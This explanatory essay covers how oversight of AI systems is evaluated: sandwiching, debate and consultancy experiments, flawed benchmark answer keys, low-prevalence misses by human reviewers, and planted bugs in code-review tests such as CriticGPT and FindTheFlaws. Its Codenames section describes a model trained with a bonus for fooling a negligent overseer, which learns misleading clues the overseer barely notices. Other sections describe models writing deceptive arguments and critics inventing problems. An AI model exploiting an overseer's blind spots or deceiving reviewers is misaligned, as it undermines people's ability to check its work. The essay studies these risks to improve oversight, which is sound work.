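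Both studies with human judges took their questions from the hard part of QuALITY. Most readers got these questions wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the story, while readers without a time limit got them right. Michael and colleagues also required that the answer depend on more than one or two sentences, so that a debater could not settle the matter with a single quotation. This makes the test harder in a useful way, but the requirement that all the untimed readers agree makes it easier, because it removes questions on which careful people differ.

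Even so, agreement did not guarantee a good answer key. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was right. They rated 10% of the answers as completely arguable and another 3% as probably or definitely wrong. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%. The unhurried readers may have agreed because they could tell which answer the question writer wanted. Judges in the experiment also had an incentive to pick the intended answer, so on a faulty question they were predicting which answer was in the key.

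In GPQA, a set of 448 questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, the knowledge gap between experts and non-experts comes from real expertise instead of a hidden text. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human scores. People with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

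Researchers mostly use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. A question was included if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. According to Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, this meant that at most one non-expert in three answered correctly.

This filter is a sensible way to find questions with a reliable answer that outsiders can't easily look up. But it makes the experts' score on the subset meaningless as a measure of expert ability. Suppose every question were equally hard, and an expert had a 65% chance of getting any of them right. Two experts would both be right on about 42% of the questions, and they would score 100% on that subset because all the other questions were removed. A third expert would still score 65% on it, because the filter selected questions on which the first two experts were lucky.

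Real questions differ in difficulty, so the filter also selects easier ones. If experts have a 90% chance on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, their average is again 65%. After the filter, about five in six of the remaining questions are easier ones, and a new expert would score 82%, up from 65% but still well below the 100% that the original experts score on the same questions.

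Filtering biases the non-experts' score in the other direction, downward. If three people guess at random among four options, at most one of them is right on 84% of questions. On those questions, which the filter keeps, their average score is 17%, while a fourth person who guessed would average 25%. An evaluator who takes both scores from the people whose answers were used for filtering will therefore overstate the gap between experts and non-experts that a sandwiching experiment needs to establish.

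The remedy is to test new people. When OpenAI released its o1 model, it recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, according to its *Learning to reason with LLMs*. They scored just under 70%, according to press coverage quoted by Human Progress, and o1 scored 78%. LabIndex, a benchmark catalogue, lists an expert accuracy of 81.3% on Diamond, which can't be the original experts' score if both experts had to answer every question correctly. It also lists 94.3% for the best models. If just under 70% is representative, experts no longer outscore the best models on Diamond, and an evaluator using it for sandwiching has to rely entirely on the stored answers.

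Those answers are hard for an outsider to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used patterns in many models' answers to look for mislabeled questions. The method flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it covered. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to agree on an option that the key marks as wrong. Either the key is mistaken or the option is a convincing wrong answer, and the paper treats the key as correct because non-experts can't reliably tell which.

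The filter also doesn't test whether an overseer can follow the reasoning behind an answer. To test this, *FindTheFlaws* (2025) adds worked solutions to 191 of the Diamond questions. Some of these solutions contain errors that experts tried to make subtle enough to deceive a non-expert.

Evaluators select people as well as questions. Khan and colleagues began with 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with others and explained their decisions. They deliberately did not use the answer key, to avoid selecting judges who had been lucky. But the 88% accuracy they reported is for careful, trained judges, and a company that assigned the same work to whoever was available might get worse results. Bowman and colleagues removed their two strongest participants. Each choice made sense for its experiment, but the two studies' non-experts are therefore different kinds of people.

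### Replacing the non-expert with a model

Experiments with people usually take several weeks to set up, and each participant may need tens of minutes for a single question. Samuel Bowman, who led the 2022 experiment, also proposed a version he called artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker language model takes the place of the non-expert, so a new idea can be tried in hours. For example, a small model might judge a debate between two larger ones on exam questions, or a model that can read only short texts might question one that has read a long document.

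If the two models differ only in ability, the weaker model's best strategy is to hand the task to the stronger one and accept its answer, so the experiment involves no oversight. Researchers have to add a conflict, for example by telling the stronger model to argue for a wrong answer. Debate has a conflict built in, which may be one reason so many model-only experiments use it.

One reader suggested a chess test in which a weak player gets advice from a strong one that sometimes recommends a random move or a harmless-looking move that loses the game. Bowman replied that he wasn't sure whether learning from such noisy advice was a problem specific to alignment. Another reader objected that debate over fixed options leaves out the interesting part of sandwiching, which was getting a person's wishes across to a more capable model. A weak model could stand in for the person here too, if it had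 a hidden goal that the strong model had to discover, but the researchers would have to write the goal themselves.

### An overseer with a known flaw

Another group of researchers replaced the overseer with a short computer program, so that they knew exactly what was wrong with it. They used a simplified form of the word game Codenames. A language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses before that.

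The overseer estimates this score, and the clue-giving model trains on the estimate. A flawless overseer compares all the words and provides the hidden ground truth. A negligent overseer ignores some of the bad words. Suppose the words closest to a clue are, in order, two good ones, a bad one that the negligent overseer ignores, two more good ones and another bad one. The true score is 2, but the negligent overseer awards 4.

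Ordinary training might never expose this flaw, because an honest clue worth 4 earns just as much. The researchers therefore paid the model extra for fooling the overseer:

*R* = *R*ₒ + α(*R*ₒ − *R*ᵣ).

Here *R*ₒ is the overseer's score, *R*ᵣ is the reference overseer's score, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α at 0.375, the misleading clue earns 4 + 0.375 × 2 = 4.75, while the honest one still earns 4. If an oversight method still works when the model has this incentive, its success is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

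With the basic method and an overseer that ignored one bad word, an α of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 words. The overseer's own score fell by only about 0.05, so the drop would have been hard to notice from that score alone. The researchers then tried a form of consultancy, in which the model also lists the words it is aiming for and the overseer checks only those against the bad words. This method needed both a worse overseer and an α of 0.75 to show a visible effect, a drop of about 0.3 in the true score.

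In a third method, a second model learned alongside the first to point out bad words that the guesser would choose too early. The overseer only had to check these criticisms, so it no longer mattered that it would have missed the bad words on its own. With a sound overseer, this method needed about 2.25 word comparisons per clue, compared with 8.96 for the basic method, but it used more computing power and scored slightly lower in the end. Neither form of help could correct an overseer's biased judgments of similarity.

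These last results follow from the way the researchers wrote the programs, as they acknowledge. For example, an overseer that never searches for bad words isn't affected by being bad at finding them. The experiment is useful because the researchers specify which weakness each method should cover, then test what happens when a model exploits the remaining weaknesses. Only experiments with people can show which weaknesses human reviewers have. If reviewers are mostly negligent, criticism from a second model could help them a great deal, but if they mostly misjudge the points put to them, it could fail to help.

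A language model is a less artificial overseer than a short program, but its weaknesses may also differ from a human's. Kenton and colleagues found that asking model judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no significant difference or made them less accurate. They suspect that the judges then paid less attention to the debaters' better arguments. They also think that standard training may favour answering questions directly over judging a debate. The hidden story may also have been in a model's training data. Michael and colleagues warn that their stories are in the public domain and were probably in GPT-4's. Khan and colleagues checked for this by asking their model judges to answer without any help. The judges scored 48%, which suggests that they did not remember much.

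Khan and colleagues' results also suggest how well a model can stand in for a human judge. Debate added 28 points for both human and model judges compared with having no adviser. Compared with consultancy, it added 22 points for the models but only 10 for the humans, who were much better at finding the truth with a single unreliable adviser. A researcher who tested only models would have been right to choose debate, but would have expected more than twice the advantage over consultancy that humans gained.

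## What reviewers are told about error rates and the assistant

The consultants in the debate experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time by design. In many tests of reviewers, evaluators likewise make half the items flawed, and say so. An even split uses a limited number of items efficiently. Suppose an overseer flags 80% of flawed items and 20% of sound ones, and the evaluator has 200 items. With 100 of each kind, both rates have a standard error of 4 percentage points. If only 1% were flawed, there would be two flawed items, and the standard error of the 80% rate would be 28 points. The evaluator would need 10,000 items to include 100 flawed ones.

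The drawback is that most items in ordinary work may be sound. A flag would then be weaker evidence of an error than it was in the test, even if the reviewer judged items the same way. The reviewer may also judge differently.

### What a flag is worth

This is how the same overseer would do on 10,000 items at three levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Flags that are right | Passed items that are flawed |
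|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% | 0.25% |

The share of flags that are right is called precision. If *p* is the prevalence, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

At 1% prevalence, someone has to follow up about 26 flags to find one real flaw. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half the flags to be right. A test with 100 sound items can't measure a rate that low, because it would produce one false alarm or none. So the even split, which is efficient for comparing the two rates, may leave too few sound items to predict precision in real use.

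Whether an assistant is worth using can also depend on the prevalence of flaws. Suppose an assistant raises a reviewer's hit rate from 80% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 25%. In 10,000 items at 50% prevalence, the reviewer finds 500 more flaws and raises 250 more false alarms. At 1% prevalence, the reviewer finds 10 more and raises 495 more false alarms.

### People miss more when flaws are rare

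These calculations hold the hit rate fixed, but people's hit rates often fall when there is little to find. The best-known evidence comes from *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Volunteers looked for a tool in pictures of overlapping objects, a rough imitation of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that a picture contained none.

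In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a member of the research team describes a later experiment in which volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the images contained one and about 40% when only 2% did, although the weapons were the same in both conditions.

False alarms usually fall too. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises the usual explanation that people demand more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner. The bias reverses when targets are very common. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which false alarms rose when 98% of simulated bags contained a target.

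Some of the misses may have happened only because people pressed the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the tool search with 20 people, half of whom could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The screen showed everyone whether targets would be common or rare.

| Prevalence | Misses, no correction allowed | Misses, correction allowed |
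|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. The remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but it could still be real, since the group had only ten people. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect.

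Some studies have found no prevalence effect at all. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy, and they point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while their own participants took less than three seconds. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

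But the effect has appeared in professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer prevalence barely changed. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in the session, where half the cases had cancer. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, since a false alarm in a test session doesn't send a healthy patient for more examinations.

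People can also miss a kind of target because it rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An evaluator who plants mostly off-by-one errors like the one in `last_page` may therefore train reviewers to look for those and overlook other kinds.

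These are all image searches, and most take seconds. A reviewer who spends ten minutes reading a program is unlikely to approve it by pressing the wrong button. Giving up early is a more plausible risk, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in code review.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports routinely run a low-prevalence test with hidden answers. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. Because the system adds the threat itself, it can score the screening officer and reveal the answer immediately. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require TIP. Under EU rules, many airports give remedial training to officers whose hit rate is too low, and those officers must pass a test before they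 return to screening.

The score is only useful if fictional threats are about as hard to spot as real ones. To check this, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. The screeners judged that 24% of the images contained visible artifacts, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images. The figure was 65% when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray and 8% when it appeared in a bag.

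Bag images with more clutter or overlapping objects had fewer such problems. If officers learn to recognise the fakes, they will do best on the easy images, and the hit rate will overstate their ability to find a well-hidden bomb. The study doesn't show how often this happens. The raters had an hour of instruction about artifacts and could display a red frame around the threat, whereas officers at work have to find it first. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that TIP still serves its purpose, since screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic.

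TIP also changes the behaviour it measures, possibly for the better, because it makes threats more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised the hit rate on the original displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added displays contained it. But adding known cases is not always the best remedy. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

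A company could plant errors in its ordinary code review in the same way. The hit rate would come from reviewers who expect planted errors, so it would apply to real use only if the company kept planting them. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by adding cases slowly, but adding 100 took nine months.

### When the assistant is usually right

Reviewers may also know how reliable their assistant is. If an experimenter randomly assigns an adviser to argue for the right or wrong answer, the adviser's conclusion carries no information. A judge who always accepts it will score 50%, so the judge has no ordinary reason to defer. *Confirmation bias* acknowledges that this design has the advantage of equal statistical power for cases where the adviser is right and cases where it is wrong. But people usually consult a model because it is right more often than they are. An experiment with a random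 adviser can't show whether knowing this makes them worse at catching its mistakes.

The researchers first reexamined the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The researchers suspect that people often answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. The message counts are weak evidence for this, since people may send more messages about hard questions.

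But the scores fit the suspicion fairly well. Participants alone got 57.2%, which means they knew about 43% of the answers if they guessed the rest. Suppose they kept those answers and accepted the model's on all other questions, where it was right 57.2% of the time. They would then score about 76%, close to their actual 75.4%. This assumes the model did as well on the questions people didn't know as on the others, which is generous. On QuALITY the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%, so participants there probably did more than defer. The strategy also stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its overseer can.

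*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments that used two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and the constructed language Lojban. Few participants would know the answers. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, typically spending about seven minutes per question. They gave an initial answer and then questioned GPT-3.5, whose own answer was correct on three of the four. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both options.

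Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the overall benefit was not significant. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, although this comparison was exploratory.

Participants chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's was wrong, which in the terms of a review is a hit rate of 37.5%. They also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so they lost about 100 correct answers and gained 72. Not all of the 72 were successes of oversight, because in 20 of them the model changed its answer during the conversation and argued for the correct one. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself, combined what it told them in different replies, or both.

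If the adviser is right half the time, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give an accuracy of about 60%, ten points better than accepting everything. If it is right 95% of the time, they would give about 80%, fifteen points worse than accepting everything. People would presumably be more suspicious of the less accurate adviser, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how an oversight method could look successful in a consultancy experiment and still do worse than accepting everything a good model says.

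The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. Participants first gave a probability for each option. They gave new probabilities after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and final ones after researching online for about 20 minutes without generative AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the questions. It also gave half the participants six suggestions for what to look up to check its answer.

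The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference (*p* = 0.19). In the first wave of 67 people, the suggestions appeared to do some harm (72% against 74%, *p* = 0.027). This effect disappeared in the second wave of 39, who had slightly different instructions and a $15 bonus for most correct answers. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions on the questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

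Doing research made participants more confident, on average, in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. They also discuss automation bias, in which people assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

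If people weigh evidence correctly, research should on average reduce their confidence in wrong answers, measured as the researchers measured it, by the logarithm of the odds. The increase therefore suggests a real error of judgement, even though finding no contradiction is a legitimate reason for somewhat more confidence and an ideal reasoner will sometimes become surer of a wrong answer. But the increase was measured on only 12 wrong answers, and the experiment can't show how much of the error came from seeing GPT-4's answer first.

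Ten more people did the research without AI help, outside the randomised comparison. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Access to GPT-4 may have moved both strong and weak researchers' scores closer to its own score of 75%, but a group of ten is too small to be sure.

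The researchers knew of no published test in which a method with human judges had beaten showing the judges an answer that a frontier model chose itself, along with its argument for that answer. They tested only simple methods, and their results don't rule out that a full debate could do better.

### Choices for the evaluator

If reviewers know that exactly half of 40 items are flawed, someone who has flagged 20 by the thirtieth item has a reason to pass the rest. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing each item at random and stating only the approximate rate. Reviewers who aren't told a rate will still guess that the test contains errors, and their guesses will differ. The evaluator can learn more by telling separate groups different rates and comparing their results on the same flawed items. The evaluator can also vary what each group is told about the assistant's reliability. *Confirmation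 bias* suggests showing some judges the model's usual answer before the oversight method begins, to see whether the method can overcome the belief this creates.

Feedback between items teaches reviewers how common flaws are, as well as how to find them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and others tried seven ways to reduce misses when targets are rare. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues found that their added displays helped by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. An evaluator should therefore withhold feedback unless reviewers will also get it in real use, for instance from planted errors.

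Finally, the evaluator can test at 50% prevalence and use the precision formula to reweight the results to a realistic rate. This assumes that reviewers behave the same way at both rates. Suppose reviewers with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% become more cautious when flaws are rare, and their false-alarm rate falls to 2%. Their hit rate will fall too, by an amount that depends on how their judgement is modelled. The common measure *d*′ converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the false-alarm position from the hit position. If *d*′ stays constant, the new hit rate is 36%. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites evidence that another measure, *d*ₐ with a slope of 0.6, is more valid when prevalence changes. If *d*ₐ stays constant instead, the new hit rate is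 55%, because this measure gives less weight to the change in false alarms.

At 1% prevalence, precision would then be 15% or 22%, compared with 4% from simple reweighting. Simple reweighting would also give a miss rate of 20%, when reviewers would really miss 45% or 64% of the flaws. Testing reviewers at low prevalence would measure these rates directly, but it requires many more items. The luggage experiment needed 40 bags to show volunteers 20 weapons in the common condition, and 1,000 bags to show them the same 20 in the rare one.

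## Errors inserted into code and worked solutions

Evaluators have to build each planted code error separately because a bug only makes sense inside a particular program, whereas an image of a gun can be added to a picture of almost any bag. If they are careless, the error may be harmless, obvious or impossible to score.

### Building one item

The first step is to choose work that is already sound. Take this function from a website's visitor statistics:

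```python
def busiest_total(visits, days):
    """Return the largest total over `days` consecutive daily visit counts."""
    best = 0
    for start in range(len(visits) - days + 1):
        best = max(best, sum(visits[start:start + days]))
    return best
```

The function adds up every run of consecutive days and keeps the largest total. With five daily counts and runs of two days, the loop starts a run at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The evaluator should read and test the function before changing it, because an existing unnoticed bug would make the "sound" version flawed too.

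Next, the evaluator inserts an off-by-one error by deleting `+ 1`. The loop now stops one position too early and skips the last run.

The evaluator then has to confirm that the change affects the result:

| Test | Shown to the overseer? | Sound version | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `busiest_total([5, 9, 8, 1, 2], 2)` | Yes | 17 | 17 |
| `busiest_total([4, 4, 4, 4], 3)` | Yes | 12 | 12 |
| `busiest_total([1, 2, 3, 9, 8], 2)` | No | 17 | 12 |

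The flawed version passes both visible tests and fails the withheld one, where the busiest days come last. An overseer who relied only on testing could easily miss this bug. A month of 30 counts contains 24 runs of seven days. If each is equally likely to be the busiest, a random test reveals the bug one time in 24, and ten random tests reveal it about 35% of the time.

Some changes look like bugs but do no harm. Suppose the evaluator had instead changed the loop to `range(len(visits))`, which seems to run past the end of the list. Python would add up a few shorter runs at the end. Visit counts are never negative, so these runs can't exceed the last full one, and the function would still return the right total. The result would change only if the list had fewer than `days` counts, a case the description doesn't cover. An evaluator who recorded this change as a bug would put a wrong label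 in the answer key.

The record of each planted error should include the changed line, the reason it is wrong, and an input that exposes it. The evaluator needs the reason to judge whether a reviewer has identified the error. A reviewer who writes that the loop skips the final days has found it. A reviewer who asks for an error message when the list is too short may be right, but that criticism applies equally to the original code, so it doesn't count as finding the planted error.

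The evaluator should also remove clues that come from the editing rather than the error, such as a leftover comment or a formatting change, but keep information that a real reviewer would have. Making a harmless edit to the correct version also helps, so that signs of editing don't reveal which version is flawed.

Finally, the evaluator keeps the sound version to make a matched pair with the flawed one, and shows each reviewer only one of the two. If 60% of reviewers who see the flawed version flag it, and 50% of those who see the sound version flag it, the bug raises the flag rate by only 10 percentage points. The evaluator could not have known this from the flawed version alone.

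### OpenAI's inserted bugs

OpenAI applied much of this procedure to code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer and writes a critique. Each comment refers to a quotation from the answer. They wanted to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for RLHF.

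The researchers took real questions and answers from OpenAI's training pipeline, choosing answers that were at least half Python code. Paid contractors edited these answers to introduce subtle bugs. For each bug, they also wrote the comment they would have left if they had caught it in a code review, and these comments served as the answer key. To produce training data, the contractor who had inserted a bug then ranked their own comment alongside three model-written critiques of the code.

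To discourage obvious bugs, the researchers gave contractors a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the models and the research team. It also selected for bugs that models tend to miss, which people don't necessarily miss, so if anything it should have put the models at a disadvantage in the later comparison with people.

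The researchers also trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code, to check that the edits weren't trivially easy to spot. Small classifiers struggled, which suggests the edits left few simple clues. Larger ones did better, but they might have succeeded either by understanding the bug or by recognising the editing. The critics did not depend on the same signals as the classifiers, since they still caught the bug about 54% of the time among the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

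For the evaluation, contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. They were given a description of the recorded bug and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each critique included that bug, whether it left out any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem. The human critiques were written by other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

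Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. By a rough extrapolation, ordinary ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match a basic version of CriticGPT.

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the contractors' poor results, in order of importance: their reviews were shorter, they didn't know some of the Python libraries, and some of the bugs were hard. Length matters because each extra comment is another chance to include the recorded bug. If each comment had an independent 20% chance of including it, a review with two comments would catch the bug 36% of the time and one with five would catch it 67% of the time. Part of the models' lead may therefore come from reporting more problems, including some that didn't exist.

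### Invented problems

The models reported nonexistent or trivial problems much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened only files in a folder called `/safedir`. Its code checked that the file's path began with `/safedir`, so it would also have accepted files in a folder called `/safedir_old`. CriticGPT caught this real security flaw, but in the same critique it overstated the importance of several other issues, including that the function opened files only for reading.

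A search procedure let the researchers choose how much CriticGPT reported. It generated 28 versions of a critique and picked the one with the highest value of

*r* + *λh*,

where *r* is the rating a trained model predicts that people would give the critique, *h* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and *λ* is a bonus for each passage. A larger *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false or trivial complaints. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to repeat the whole training process for each one.

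Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than critiques people wrote alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the critiques people wrote alone. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem, so a false comment could do harm even when a person could delete it.

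### Inserted bugs and natural ones

McAleese and colleagues also tested the critics on natural bugs, taken from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had scored low because of a clear problem. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

The natural bugs were easier for people to find and less severe on average, as might be expected, since a person had already caught every one of them. Neither set is a fair sample of ChatGPT's mistakes, because they include only bugs that somebody noticed or thought to insert. Comparing natural and inserted bugs of similar difficulty would be a better test of whether planted errors are realistic.

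Training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely inserted. As a result, without the search procedure, its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. On natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. An evaluator who had tested it only on inserted bugs would have missed this weakness.

The researchers then looked for errors that people had overlooked. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The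 two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a persuasive critique may have lowered some ratings.

In another experiment, which had a stricter answer key, the researchers collected pairs of solutions to hard programming-competition problems, each with one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. A critic got credit only if it improved the contractor's verdict, not just for listing many possible problems. Critiques from an early model did not significantly help the contractors choose. The researchers had needed many attempts to generate pairs hard enough to challenge people, and they suspect that a single critique used too little computing power to find the resulting bugs.

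### What the recorded bug adds

Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique included the recorded bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about the overall quality of two critiques when the code was ordinary low-rated code without a recorded bug. They agreed much more often when the code had an inserted bug and a description of it. Having a definite error to look for probably helped, though the inserted bugs may also have been clearer.

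This agreement appears to have helped with training. Critics trained only on unedited code did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs, at least when GPT-4 did the scoring. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings gave these critics a poorer training signal.

Rater agreement doesn't help with older bugs that nobody recorded. A critique that finds only one of these bugs counts as a miss on the main measure. The comprehensiveness question partly makes up for this, but raters agree less about it.

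The code in these tests was also short, and the work focused on errors that a reviewer can point to in one place. OpenAI later wrote on its alignment blog that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can also reason, access the whole code repository and run programs. Developers can tell it to report only the most critical problems or as many as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex had higher recall and precision than GPT-5.

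To test a reviewer with this much access on `busiest_total`, the evaluator would have to supply the rest of the website's code but keep the withheld test and any record of the deleted `+ 1` out of the repository.

### Worked solutions with marked errors

*FindTheFlaws* extends the idea beyond code. It consists of five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, and most of the flawed ones come with an expert's account of what is wrong. The errors have quite different origins:

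| Dataset | Subject | Where the flawed solutions came from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, physics, engineering, computing and finance | GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution, and people corrected the result |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, physics and chemistry | GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution, and specialists usually revised it |
| Python650 | Competition programming | GPT-4 inserted a bug into a human's correct program, and tests confirmed it |
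| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | GPT-4 made its own mistakes on questions chosen to be hard for it |
| CELS | Contract law, evidence law, Lojban and surgery | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers to each question |

The first three datasets contain planted errors, while the errors in Adversarial MedQA are natural. Those in CELS fall in between, because nobody asked the model for a specific error, but it had to defend a wrong answer in half the arguments.

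Inserted errors need to be checked because some don't change the result. In four of the 95 altered TheoremQA solutions, a serious calculation error led by coincidence to the correct final answer. An overseer would miss these errors by comparing only final answers, but could find them by following the steps. For Python650, the researchers kept only altered programs that failed at least one of the original tests, then selected 325 whose bugs GPT-4 had not detected.

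The errors in GPQA Diamond Plus had to be subtle, but clear enough for other specialists to agree on which step went wrong first. Specialists changed 165 of the 198 drafts. In 19 cases the researchers changed the answer options, most often because the specialists couldn't write a good deceptive argument with the original ones. The researchers set aside seven questions because the specialists disagreed with the original question writers, which left 191.

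### What the experts could agree on

The medical dataset needed the most repair. Two clinicians assessed each of 319 questions, spending a median of 29 minutes on each. Individual clinicians agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 questions neither clinician chose the official answer, and the researchers excluded these from their main results. Some of those official answers may have been wrong or reflected American medical practice, which the mostly UK-based clinicians didn't follow. Others may have been right but the questions difficult, so excluding them could also have made the test easier.

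Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. For the clinician who had assessed every question, agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. The questions assessed before and after were different, so the information may not have caused the whole change, but the result suggests that people who write an answer key also respond to what they know about error rates.

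In CELS, at least two experts reviewed each sentence of 452 arguments. A sentence counted as flawed if two reviewers found a problem and as sound if none did. The researchers labeled sentences ambiguous if only one reviewer objected, and left these out of the scoring (890 of 4,843 sentences, or about 18%). As with the medical questions, the excluded sentences probably include both errors that one expert missed and correct sentences that one expert wrongly flagged.

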